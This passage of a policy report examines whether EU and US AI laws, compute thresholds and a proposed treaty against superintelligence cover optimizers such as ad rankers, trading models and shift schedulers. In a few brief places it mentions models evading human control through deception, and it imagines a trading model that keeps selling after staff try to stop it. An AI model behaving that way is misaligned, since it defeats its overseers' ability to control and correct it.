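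The ban fits feeds even less well. The small rise in dislike of the other party that Piccardi and colleagues measured could matter greatly to a country if it affected millions of people, but it is hard to call it significant harm to any one of them. A recommender would be a better candidate for the ban if someone could show that it had learned to change its users' tastes to get more clicks.

The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them only took effect on August 2, 2026, so what the bans cover is still mostly a matter of interpretation.

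### The recommender entry that Parliament wanted

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to classify recommender systems as high-risk when very large social media platforms use them to recommend user-generated content. Its text listed them under justice and democratic processes. Parliament and the Council dropped the entry from the final Act during negotiations.

Even Parliament's version might not have covered the ad ranker, because the term "user-generated content" describes a friend's post or an amateur video better than a paid ad. It would not have covered smaller platforms either.

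Under the European Commission's draft, a general recommender that also shows political content is explicitly not high-risk, even if it can influence political opinions, because the provider would have to specifically intend to affect how people vote or whether they vote. On that reading, the hostility that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ranked feed was incidental, because the ranking's objective was engagement.

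The intended-purpose test has a serious weakness when applied to optimizers. Much of the harm that researchers have measured is a side effect of pursuing some other objective, and the test covers that harm only where the system's purpose happens to be on the high-risk list, as with job ads. The test's advantage is that a provider knows its system's purpose before release. If the tier depended on side effects, a company might not learn that its system was high-risk until it had already harmed people.

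### Adding to the list

The Commission has to check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. Its first review, dated May 20, 2026, proposed no new high-risk uses. Most of the rules had not started to apply, and many member states thought it was too early to amend them.

The review drew on a consultation in the summer of 2025 that received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organizations. About 20% of respondents wanted to add to the high-risk list or extend it. The European Commission reports that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but according to a footnote, it counted everyone who didn't comment on the question, so the number who were actually satisfied is unknown.

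Several respondents asked the Commission to widen the infrastructure entry beyond safety components to include systems that keep infrastructure reliable and running. The change would cover many network optimizers, as long as they counted as AI systems. The Commission said it would monitor how widely companies use such systems and what harm they cause.

It also examined 3,791 reports from an OECD database of AI incidents, most of which come from the media. Such reports are a poor way to find the harm that optimizers do, because they cover newsworthy events such as driverless car crashes and miss cases where there is no incident to report, such as a woman never being shown an ad for a lumber job.

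If the Commission did find enough evidence, Article 7 would let it add a high-risk use without new legislation, on two conditions. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and it must pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The limit to existing areas reflects how the EU divides power. Its treaties let lawmakers delegate only non-essential changes to the Commission, and extending the Act to a whole new field, such as financial trading, is arguably a choice for elected lawmakers. For the uses discussed here, that has uneven results:

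| Use | Existing area | Could the Commission add it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth allocation | Critical infrastructure | Yes, if the risk is great enough |
| Housing ads | Essential private services | Probably |
| Ranking of political posts | Democratic processes | Arguably, though lawmakers dropped a similar entry |
| Trading, most consumer pricing, warehouse routing | None that clearly fits | No |

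More broadly, the European Commission has held back because other EU laws already deal with many of these problems. Several respondents raised addictive design (features that keep people using a service compulsively). The Commission replied that Article 5 already covers the most harmful cases, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act may cover others. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks from their algorithms. The Commission still marked addictive design for close monitoring.

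Respondents who wanted a longer list apparently found this protection incomplete, and the Commission partly agrees. It says elsewhere in the review that other laws approach the issues "from different angles, with different mechanisms of enforcement", and might not sufficiently address the risks of certain unacceptable practices. The overlap is also uneven, since the Digital Services Act doesn't cover warehouses or gas stations, and assessing the risks of a whole platform differs from testing one system before its release.

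The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas themselves until August 2, 2028, the day the last of the high-risk duties begin to apply.

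## What do US federal orders and bills cover?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Federal law defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include all five example systems, but the definition alone imposes no duties. Presidents and members of Congress have added narrower categories, mostly for the most advanced general-purpose models, and an ad ranker or a trading model fits almost none of them.

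### A definition that covers nearly everything

Congress wrote the definition in 2020 for a law that coordinates federal AI research. Under section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024), AI is "a machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people define. A second sentence describes these systems as taking in information about an environment, turning it into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using the models to propose information or actions.

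All five example systems pursue an objective that a company has set, and their outputs affect either the physical world or a digital one.

The US definition has no exclusion for optimization, unlike the European Commission's guidelines. The bandwidth allocator therefore qualifies, because a traffic forecast that moves capacity between areas is a prediction that influences an environment. A shift scheduler based on logistic regression also qualifies more easily than in the EU, because software fits the regression automatically. The main doubt is about a points table that a manager writes by hand. It makes recommendations, as the definition's first sentence requires, but no automated analysis produces it. The second sentence mentions automated analysis, but Congress worded it as a description, so it isn't clear whether a system has to match it.

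Other federal documents reuse this definition. *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* notes that President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14179 kept it as a working definition of AI. Nearly every optimizer meets this definition, so who has duties depends on the narrower categories in each order or bill.

### The 2023 order on "dual-use" models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", including how they trained and secured them and how the models did in safety tests. A model had to meet every part of the definition:

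| Condition | Does a large ad ranker like Meta's GEM meet it? |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Arguable. The data come from all of Meta's apps but mostly record how people respond to content and ads |
| Generally uses self-supervision (learning from patterns in the data, such as the next word, without human labels) | Partly. Predicting the next action in someone's history is similar |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | Yes, if lookup tables count. GEM has trillions of sparse parameters but only "billions" of dense ones |
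| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Probably not. It handles many products but always makes the same kind of prediction |
| Performs very well, or easily could, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | No. It estimates the chance of a click or a purchase |

The order gave three examples of such threats: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These were only examples, and the order also mentioned "national economic security", so someone could have argued that a trading model able to destabilize markets was dangerous enough. But the model would still have failed the fourth condition, because a model that forecasts prices is useful in very few contexts.

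The Commerce Department was supposed to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the requirement applied to "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reporting duty was for companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, so the interim threshold was probably meant only to select which of those models had to be reported. Read literally, though, "any model" would have included a big enough ad ranker, even one that met none of the conditions in the table. GEM may not have reached the threshold anyway, since at the training rate assumed earlier it would take about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

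The order also had a threshold for computing clusters, and this one applied regardless of what the owner used them for. It covered machines in a single data center, connected by fast networking, that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. If each of XTX Markets' 25,000 GPUs performed 1,145 trillion operations a second, the speed of one of GEM's optimized programs, together they would reach about 2.9 × 10¹⁹, less than a third of the threshold. A trading firm with around 90,000 such chips in one place would have had to report the cluster's location and computing power, but having the cluster would not by itself have required the firm to report on its models.

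Other parts of Biden's order addressed optimizers according to their use. The order required the housing department to issue guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to housing ads that platforms deliver by algorithm, and the Labor Department to publish principles for employers that use AI. These instructions fit the evidence on ad delivery and shift scheduling much better than the reporting rules did. But such guidance only explains existing law, and the employer principles were voluntary.

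Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### AI that the government itself uses

Federal agencies have separate rules for their own AI. Trump's Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for agencies but left out AI "embedded within common commercial products", such as word processors and map navigation systems. A navigation app that predicts traffic and picks the fastest route is an optimizer, and it does much the same job as a warehouse robot planner.

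The exclusion sensibly spares agencies from each assessing the same map app, but it is hard to apply to less familiar products. If a veterans' hospital buys off-the-shelf software that ranks nurses for shifts, the vendor could call it a common commercial product with some AI inside. The hospital's staff could reply that the order also covers AI embedded in other systems, and that ranking people is the software's main function. That reply has some force, but the point about main function would also apply to a map app, whose main function is finding routes.

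Congress put nearly the same exclusion into the Advancing American AI Act in 2022, so it applies to agencies' duties under that law regardless of the White House budget office's memos. The office's March 2024 memo, M-24-10, otherwise defined AI broadly. Under the memo, no system was too simple to qualify as AI, whereas the European Commission excludes simple prediction.

Its replacement, M-25-21 from April 2025, applies most of its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The nurse scheduler could well meet that test, since nurses who lose shifts also lose pay. Software that allocates bandwidth in an office building almost certainly wouldn't. The memo applies only to federal agencies, so a private hospital could use the same scheduler without any of these safeguards.

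### A classified threshold

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a category of "covered frontier models" without defining it. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for coverage. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

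The order defines its scope by one kind of capability. It sets no minimum size and doesn't require a model to be general, so a small, specialized model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers could in principle qualify. None of the five example systems could qualify, because none can write code.

The order is more relevant to the security of optimizers than to the decisions they make. It directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure find and patch security flaws, which could keep hackers out of a bandwidth allocator. It does not cover whether the allocator shares capacity sensibly.

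Outsiders can't check much of this because the benchmarking process is classified, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the voluntary framework. The order does let developers ask whether a model in development qualifies, so by Schuett's criteria it is fairly practicable for them but not at all precise for anyone else. The Congressional Research Service adds that narrow criteria, or developers who decline to take part, could leave gaps.

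### Export controls against one developer

The order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare, a legal publication, recounts this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, which seems fair because developers now have good reason to seek approval even though no rule requires it.

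Commerce didn't need a definition of a covered model to act against a single company. The Congressional Research Service's description of the case mentions advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests the same concern as in the June order, but other companies can't tell from this what would trigger similar action. An ad platform or trading firm is an unlikely target if the government is looking for hacking ability, but there is no published test that would rule out action against it.

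The government still focuses on the same few companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tests

Several members of Congress want binding rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since released a revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The definitions discussed here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

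That bill starts from the broad definition of AI in the U.S. Code and narrows it twice. A "foundation model" is an AI model that passes three tests, and a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations:

| Test | Ad ranker | Trading model |
|---|---|---|
| "Trained on a broad data set" | Arguable, as under the 2023 order | Doubtful if it learns only from market data |
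| "Designed for generality of output" | No, it outputs probabilities of a few actions | No, it outputs forecasts and orders |
| "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Probably not, since clicks and purchases are closely related | No |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Unknown for GEM, because Meta hasn't published the total | Unknown, because firms rarely publish such figures |

Both systems fail the second test, so the amount of computation doesn't matter. It also doesn't matter that companies run these models in-house instead of selling access, because the bill covers foundation models "used" in commerce as well as those made available to others, and it requires large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a frontier model internally.

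A ranker adapted from a general-purpose model is harder to classify. YouTube's recommender, which began as a language model, is far too small to qualify, but a company could adapt a much larger model in the same way. The bill counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, so the company would have to argue that its ranker is no longer designed for general output. It would probably win, because the test concerns the model's design, not everything the model might still be able to do.

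### When ad spending counts but the ad model doesn't

The FRONTIER Act also sorts developers by size. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It becomes "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

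The bill's definition of AI spending relies on the broad meaning of AI in the U.S. Code, so money spent on an ad ranker counts toward the tiers even though the bill doesn't regulate the ranker. Suppose a hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue spends $900 million on ad models and $150 million on a language model that passes 10²⁶ operations. Its AI spending comes to $1.05 billion, which makes it a large frontier developer. It must then publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit each year. The plan has to cover all the company's frontier models, but the language model is the only one. The ad models don't have to be covered, although they account for six-sevenths of the spending that put the company in the higher tier.

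The tiers apply only to companies that already meet a definition based on models, so their scope does not depend on the entity alone. A trading firm could spend $10 billion on price forecasting and have no duties, because it would never have trained a frontier model.

The Commerce Department couldn't close this gap by regulation. The bill lets it raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them, and gives it no power to change the three tests for a foundation model.

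### Which disasters would count

Even if an optimizer were a frontier model, most of the harm it could plausibly do would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

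If a trading model misread the market and its selling wiped $5 billion off share prices in ten minutes, the shareholders' losses wouldn't count, because the bill excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property. A regulator might argue that a model which kept selling after staff tried to stop it had evaded control, but would still need $1 billion in damage of some other kind. Skewed job ads and higher gasoline margins fit the definition even less, because they build up over many small decisions rather than in one incident.

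The narrow scope is deliberate. The sponsors want to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable general-purpose models, so it is reasonable to leave out a system that picks ads. The exclusion of share prices is harder to defend, because most people would call it a catastrophe if a model crashed the stock market. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid counting a fall in a developer's own share price after an accident, but narrower wording could have done that.

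### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals followed in late 2026. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, says the bill targets the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs refers to "frontier artificial intelligence" and "frontier labs" but doesn't give a threshold for either.

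How these terms are defined will matter more for ad rankers than for trading models. A definition based only on training computation could eventually cover a very large ad ranker, but it would cover a trading model only if that model were trained with an enormous amount of computation. A definition that copied the FRONTIER Act's generality test would exclude both systems at any size. The two proposals probably cover neither system, given their sponsors' emphasis on frontier developers.

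Requiring approval before release would also work poorly for ad-ranking models. They train continuously, so a regulator would have to decide how much a model must change to count as new, as under the EU's rule on significant design changes.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule would fit optimizers unusually well. Applied to ad rankers, it could cover skewed delivery of job ads, which can happen without anyone intending it. The rule might matter more than any test before release, although a woman who never saw a job ad would still struggle to prove what she had lost.

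### A bill aimed at particular decisions

These proposals regulate the developers of models, and most organizations that use optimizers, such as a supermarket that buys a shift scheduler, aren't developers in this sense. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that a federal draft circulating in June likewise left most organizations that deploy AI outside its direct scope.

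The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, among proposals that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, covered algorithms that rank or deliver information material to important decisions in areas such as employment and housing. That wording fits the delivery of job ads quite closely, and it would also cover housing ads, which the EU's high-risk list leaves out. It would cover the shift scheduler too if the ranking affects pay or other terms of work. The robot planner, the bandwidth allocator and the trading model would mostly fall outside it, since they don't make decisions about particular people.

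## Do training-compute thresholds reach them?

Training the largest ad-ranking models probably uses enough computation to pass some of the thresholds in AI laws. The rules still don't cover these models, because each threshold applies only to models that can do many different tasks.

### The thresholds and their conditions

The European Union uses two thresholds, and California and New York share a third:

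| Training computation (FLOP) | Where it applies | What else the model must be | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | EU, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | Able to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| More than 10²⁵ | EU, as a presumption of "systemic risk" | A general-purpose model | The same, plus risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
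| More than 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | A "foundation model" | A public report on each new model, and from large developers a plan for catastrophic risks |
| More than 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | A "foundation model" | Much the same, with most incident reports due within 72 hours |

The 10²⁵ figure is in the AI Act itself. The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026.

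None of these numbers seems to have changed in 2026. The European Parliament and Council kept the 10²⁵ threshold in their July amendment, along with the European Commission's power to adjust it. In May, the Commission still listed only the July 2025 version of its guidelines. New York did rewrite the rest of its law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a renegotiated one on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word.

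California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model by the same three tests as the federal FRONTIER Act. Ad rankers and trading models don't meet that definition either, mainly because they aren't designed for general output.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty doesn't cover the definition of "foundation model", so the department could suggest a different compute threshold without considering whether the law should cover narrow systems.

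### Large models that the EU leaves out

The EU's indicator combines a training-compute threshold with a type of output. The European Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output. It added images and video generated from text because they can serve many purposes.

Even a model that passes both parts is excluded if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. The Commission illustrates this with models that all used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

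| Model | Right kind of output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcriber | Yes, it writes text | No, it only transcribes |
| Chess or video game player | No | No |
| Model of weather patterns | No | No |

Like the chess player, an ad ranker fails on output type however much computation went into training it, because it outputs probabilities. A trading model resembles the weather model, since both forecast how a complicated system will develop. Kuaishou's OneRec is generative, but it generates codes for videos instead of language.

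Conversely, a model that does not meet the indicator is still general-purpose if, unusually, it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A regulator would struggle to apply this exception to an ad ranker, because choosing between shoe ads and choosing between phone ads barely differ as tasks.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the 10²⁵ presumption, but only if the model is general-purpose. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the EU market due to a model's reach, and few models reach more people than the one that ranks ads on a large social platform, but reach doesn't make a narrow model eligible for designation.

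### How quickly a cluster gets there

One of the two methods that the Commission suggests for estimating training computation multiplies four figures:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and together they do 4 × 10¹⁸.

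| Threshold | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days |

A big ad platform could plausibly use these amounts. At the rate assumed earlier for Meta's GEM, 9 × 10²² operations a day, training would pass 10²³ in a little over a day and 10²⁵ in about 111 days. A trading firm with 25,000 such chips could pass 10²⁵ in 12 days if it used them all for one model.

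A shift scheduler, at the other extreme, takes very little compute to train. Fitting a logistic regression with ten inputs to 100,000 past shifts, with 100 passes through the data, takes very roughly 6 × 10⁸ operations, which a phone can do in about a second. The 10²⁶ threshold is more than 10¹⁷ times higher. Yet the scheduler is the only one of the five systems whose use is clearly high-risk under the EU Act.

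### Counting operations in a recommender

For language models, people often use the rule of thumb mentioned earlier:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This assumes that the model is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. The European Commission offers the formula only for some large, dense language models, and recommenders with huge lookup tables are not dense.

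Take an invented ad ranker that has a trillion parameters in its tables and 2 billion in its neural network, and trains on a trillion impressions. Each impression uses only a few hundred rows of the tables, and fetching a row takes almost no arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic happens in the neural network, and the amount depends on how much of the person's history the network reads:

| What the estimate counts | Operations |
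|---|---|
| All parameters, once per impression | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| The neural network, once per impression | 1.2 × 10²² |
| The neural network, once for each of 1,000 past actions per impression | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The first estimate is wrong for any such model because it assumes that each impression uses the entire table. Either of the other two could be right, depending on the design. The total is below every threshold if the network receives a ready-made summary of the person's history, but above the EU's threshold for systemic risk if it rereads all 1,000 actions for each impression. Training on whole histories at once, as Zhai and colleagues did, falls between the two because one pass provides many predictions.

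A company can avoid this problem by counting chips and hours instead. The Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders usually know neither the hours nor the efficiency, and they can learn very little from a published parameter count. This weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, which is that outsiders can check them.

Meta trains its live ad rankers by distillation from GEM. The Commission says that a model's training total need not include the computation used to train a "parent" model it learned from, so the live rankers' totals could leave out GEM's training. A rule based on computation alone might then cover GEM but not the models that choose the ads.

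### When does the count stop?

A language model's developer usually finishes a main training run, refines the model and releases it. A recommender keeps training on new clicks while it is in use. One that used 5 × 10²² operations a day for training would pass 10²⁵ after 200 days and 10²⁶ after five and a half years, perhaps without becoming much more capable, because a lot of that training replaces information about last year's ads. If engineers retrained it from scratch every six months, no version would reach 10²⁵.

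The European Commission's rules for general-purpose models would prevent the simplest ways of resetting a model's training-compute count. Under these rules, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes everything the same company does to it afterwards, even after release. If engineers copy an old network's parameters into a new model, they also have to add the computation that produced those parameters to the new model's count.

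SB 53 is vaguer, because its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Training an ad ranker on one day of new clicks is hardly a material modification, but training it on a year of them might be. Nobody has had to settle this, since ad rankers aren't foundation models. Lawmakers who wanted a compute threshold to cover recommenders could base it on compute used per year, which is how Zhai and colleagues measured it.

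### Adapting a general model

The generality test is harder to apply when a recommender is adapted from a general-purpose model, as YouTube's was. The result depends partly on who adapts the model.

If the same company builds both the general-purpose model and the recommender, the European Commission's broad definition of a model's lifecycle may apply. Under a literal reading, a recommender that Google makes from a Gemini model is a later stage of that general-purpose model, not a new model. Google would have to update the model's documentation to cover the recommender and, if the original model posed systemic risks, assess those risks continuously. But the Commission also says that a model that can't do a wide range of tasks isn't general-purpose, and the final stage of training made YouTube's model a specialist. The Commission doesn't explain in its guidelines which rule takes precedence.

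The compute threshold might not exclude YouTube's model either. The second stage of its training used far fewer than 10²³ operations, but the total would have to include the training of the original language model. That model has 900 million active parameters, so its training would have passed 10²³ operations by itself if it used about 18.5 trillion tokens. That number is realistic, since the Commission lists small language models trained on as many as 36 trillion.

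Keeping the recommender in-house wouldn't exempt the company from these duties. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing a general-purpose model on the market if that use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU. California is more lenient. A developer has to publish a report when it makes a frontier model available to a third party, and showing someone an ad probably doesn't count. Large developers must still assess any catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally.

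Suppose a retailer downloads another company's general model, which took 10²⁴ operations to train, and trains it further on shoppers' purchase histories. The Commission treats the retailer as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the retailer's own training must use more than a third of the original computation, here about 3.3 × 10²³ operations. The hypothetical cluster would take 23 hours to perform that many operations, but YouTube's second stage used less than a hundredth of that number. If the retailer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk.

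A retailer that passes this test has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. It may not have to do even that, because turning a general model into a product ranker makes it less general. A model trained so heavily that it can do nothing else is no longer a general-purpose model, so more drastic changes could mean fewer duties.

Many companies will build a general model into their software without retraining it. Such a company is unlikely to have duties under the general-purpose rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but it must still follow any rules for AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier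 developers. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model probably isn't one either, since a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

So the original developer normally keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds the recommender has only the duties that come with the recommender's use. A recommender that shows people targeted job ads is high-risk in the EU whichever model it uses. The model duties concern copyright, documentation and severe risks. They would do little to prevent the harms described earlier, because none of them requires anyone to check whether women see an ad for a lumber job.

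The European Parliament and Council's July amendment does affect who supervises these products. Under it, the Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, even systems that aren't part of a very large platform. A company that builds a shift scheduler on its own language model would therefore usually answer to the AI Office rather than a national regulator.

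### Is computation a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defense of such thresholds, proposes using training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, not to decide which precautions a developer must take. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, and it rises with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

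The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a limit on computation can apply before a model is trained. Its researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say nobody knows that until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model.

A filter should also leave most developers alone. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the EU's 10²³ threshold and another 126 possibly above it. A regulator could manage that many, though the number would be larger now.

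Hooker argues the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. Better data and methods let small models do what once required large ones, and a developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training.

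Later evidence mostly supports Hooker on this point. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which they considered close to the frontier at the time, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American one.

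The numbers are also somewhat arbitrary. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² as its indicator of a general-purpose model, then raised it tenfold in the final guidelines. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind the first figure were academic research projects, which it didn't think the Act should cover.

Much of this criticism is compatible with Heim and Koessler's position, because a filter can be wrong about individual models if somebody then examines them more closely. The EU's 10²⁵ rule works roughly like that, since a developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission decides. California and New York have no such second step, so a foundation model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside both laws, however dangerous it is.

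Training compute is a poor filter for optimizers, even by its defenders' standards, because it tracks capability only among models of the same type. The pricing algorithms that learned to punish price cuts in Calvano and colleagues' simulations were little more than tables of numbers. A threshold low enough to include them would also include a large share of the world's software. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations could include GEM but miss a scheduler that takes shifts away from workers.

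### A treaty without a generality test

The draft treaty in Scher and colleagues' MIRI report goes much further than any existing law. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, perhaps for decades. As outlined in the report, these limits apply to AI training whether or not the model is general-purpose.

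That would bring in some optimizers that current laws miss. The estimates below assume that the count never resets:

| Model | Estimated training computation | Under the proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| GEM, at the rate assumed earlier | 9 × 10²² a day | Monitored from the first few hours, banned after 11 days |
| Zhai and colleagues' largest recommender | About 3 × 10²³ a year | Monitored, then banned after about three years |
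| A robot-forecasting model with a billion parameters | About 10²² | On the border of monitoring |
| A shift scheduler based on logistic regression | About 6 × 10⁸ | Unaffected |

MIRI set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. It chose 10²² floating-point operations as the lower limit so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't cross it by accident. Ad platforms have far more computing power than those users and could cross it quickly.

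Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, and their plan lets people keep using existing models. That works better for a chatbot, which is still useful a year after its training ends, than for a recommender, which has to be trained on data about this week's videos or ads to predict who will want them. A company could stay under the compute limit by training smaller models or restarting training from scratch more often, but its predictions would probably get worse.

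Negotiators could write an exemption for ordinary products. Basing it on outputs, as the EU does, would exempt GEM and the robot planner, since neither generates language. A narrower exemption might cover only models that choose from a fixed catalogue and whose developers didn't start from a general model.

Any such exemption would require inspectors to confirm that a model is what its developer calls it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of verification. YouTube's model could still write free text before its final training, so a company could build a fairly general model and call it a recommender. Counting operations is much easier than judging what a model might be able to do.

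MIRI's plan for the monitored range offers a partial solution. Monitors would probably keep a list of approved algorithms, all from before the agreement, and flag anything newer. A platform could then keep training a familiar kind of recommender with up to 10²⁴ operations but couldn't try a new design. The largest ad models would need a separate exemption or a higher limit, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revise the numbers.

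By Schuett's standard, a treaty against superintelligence that bans ad rankers is over-inclusive, because a model that outputs click probabilities is very unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and give up some of AI's benefits. If they are right about the danger, restricting ad rankers may be justified to get a rule that is hard to cheat. That justification depends entirely on the risk from general models, and the rule would not help people harmed by a small optimizer.

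## Which other laws govern ranking, pricing and dispatch algorithms?

Several laws regulate a function, such as ordering a feed, setting a price or dispatching a driver, and apply to whatever software performs it. A law about assigning deliveries can therefore cover a points table that ranks couriers, even though the table takes almost no computation and may not count as AI. The EU, China, New York and California all have laws like this, which together cover much of what AI laws don't.

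Other laws already deal with many AI incidents in Europe. In its review of the AI Act, the European Commission found that almost half of the AI incidents it examined either fell outside the Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU laws. But many of those incidents concerned privacy, copyright or military AI, so the figure is weak evidence about optimizers.

### Feeds and ads in Europe

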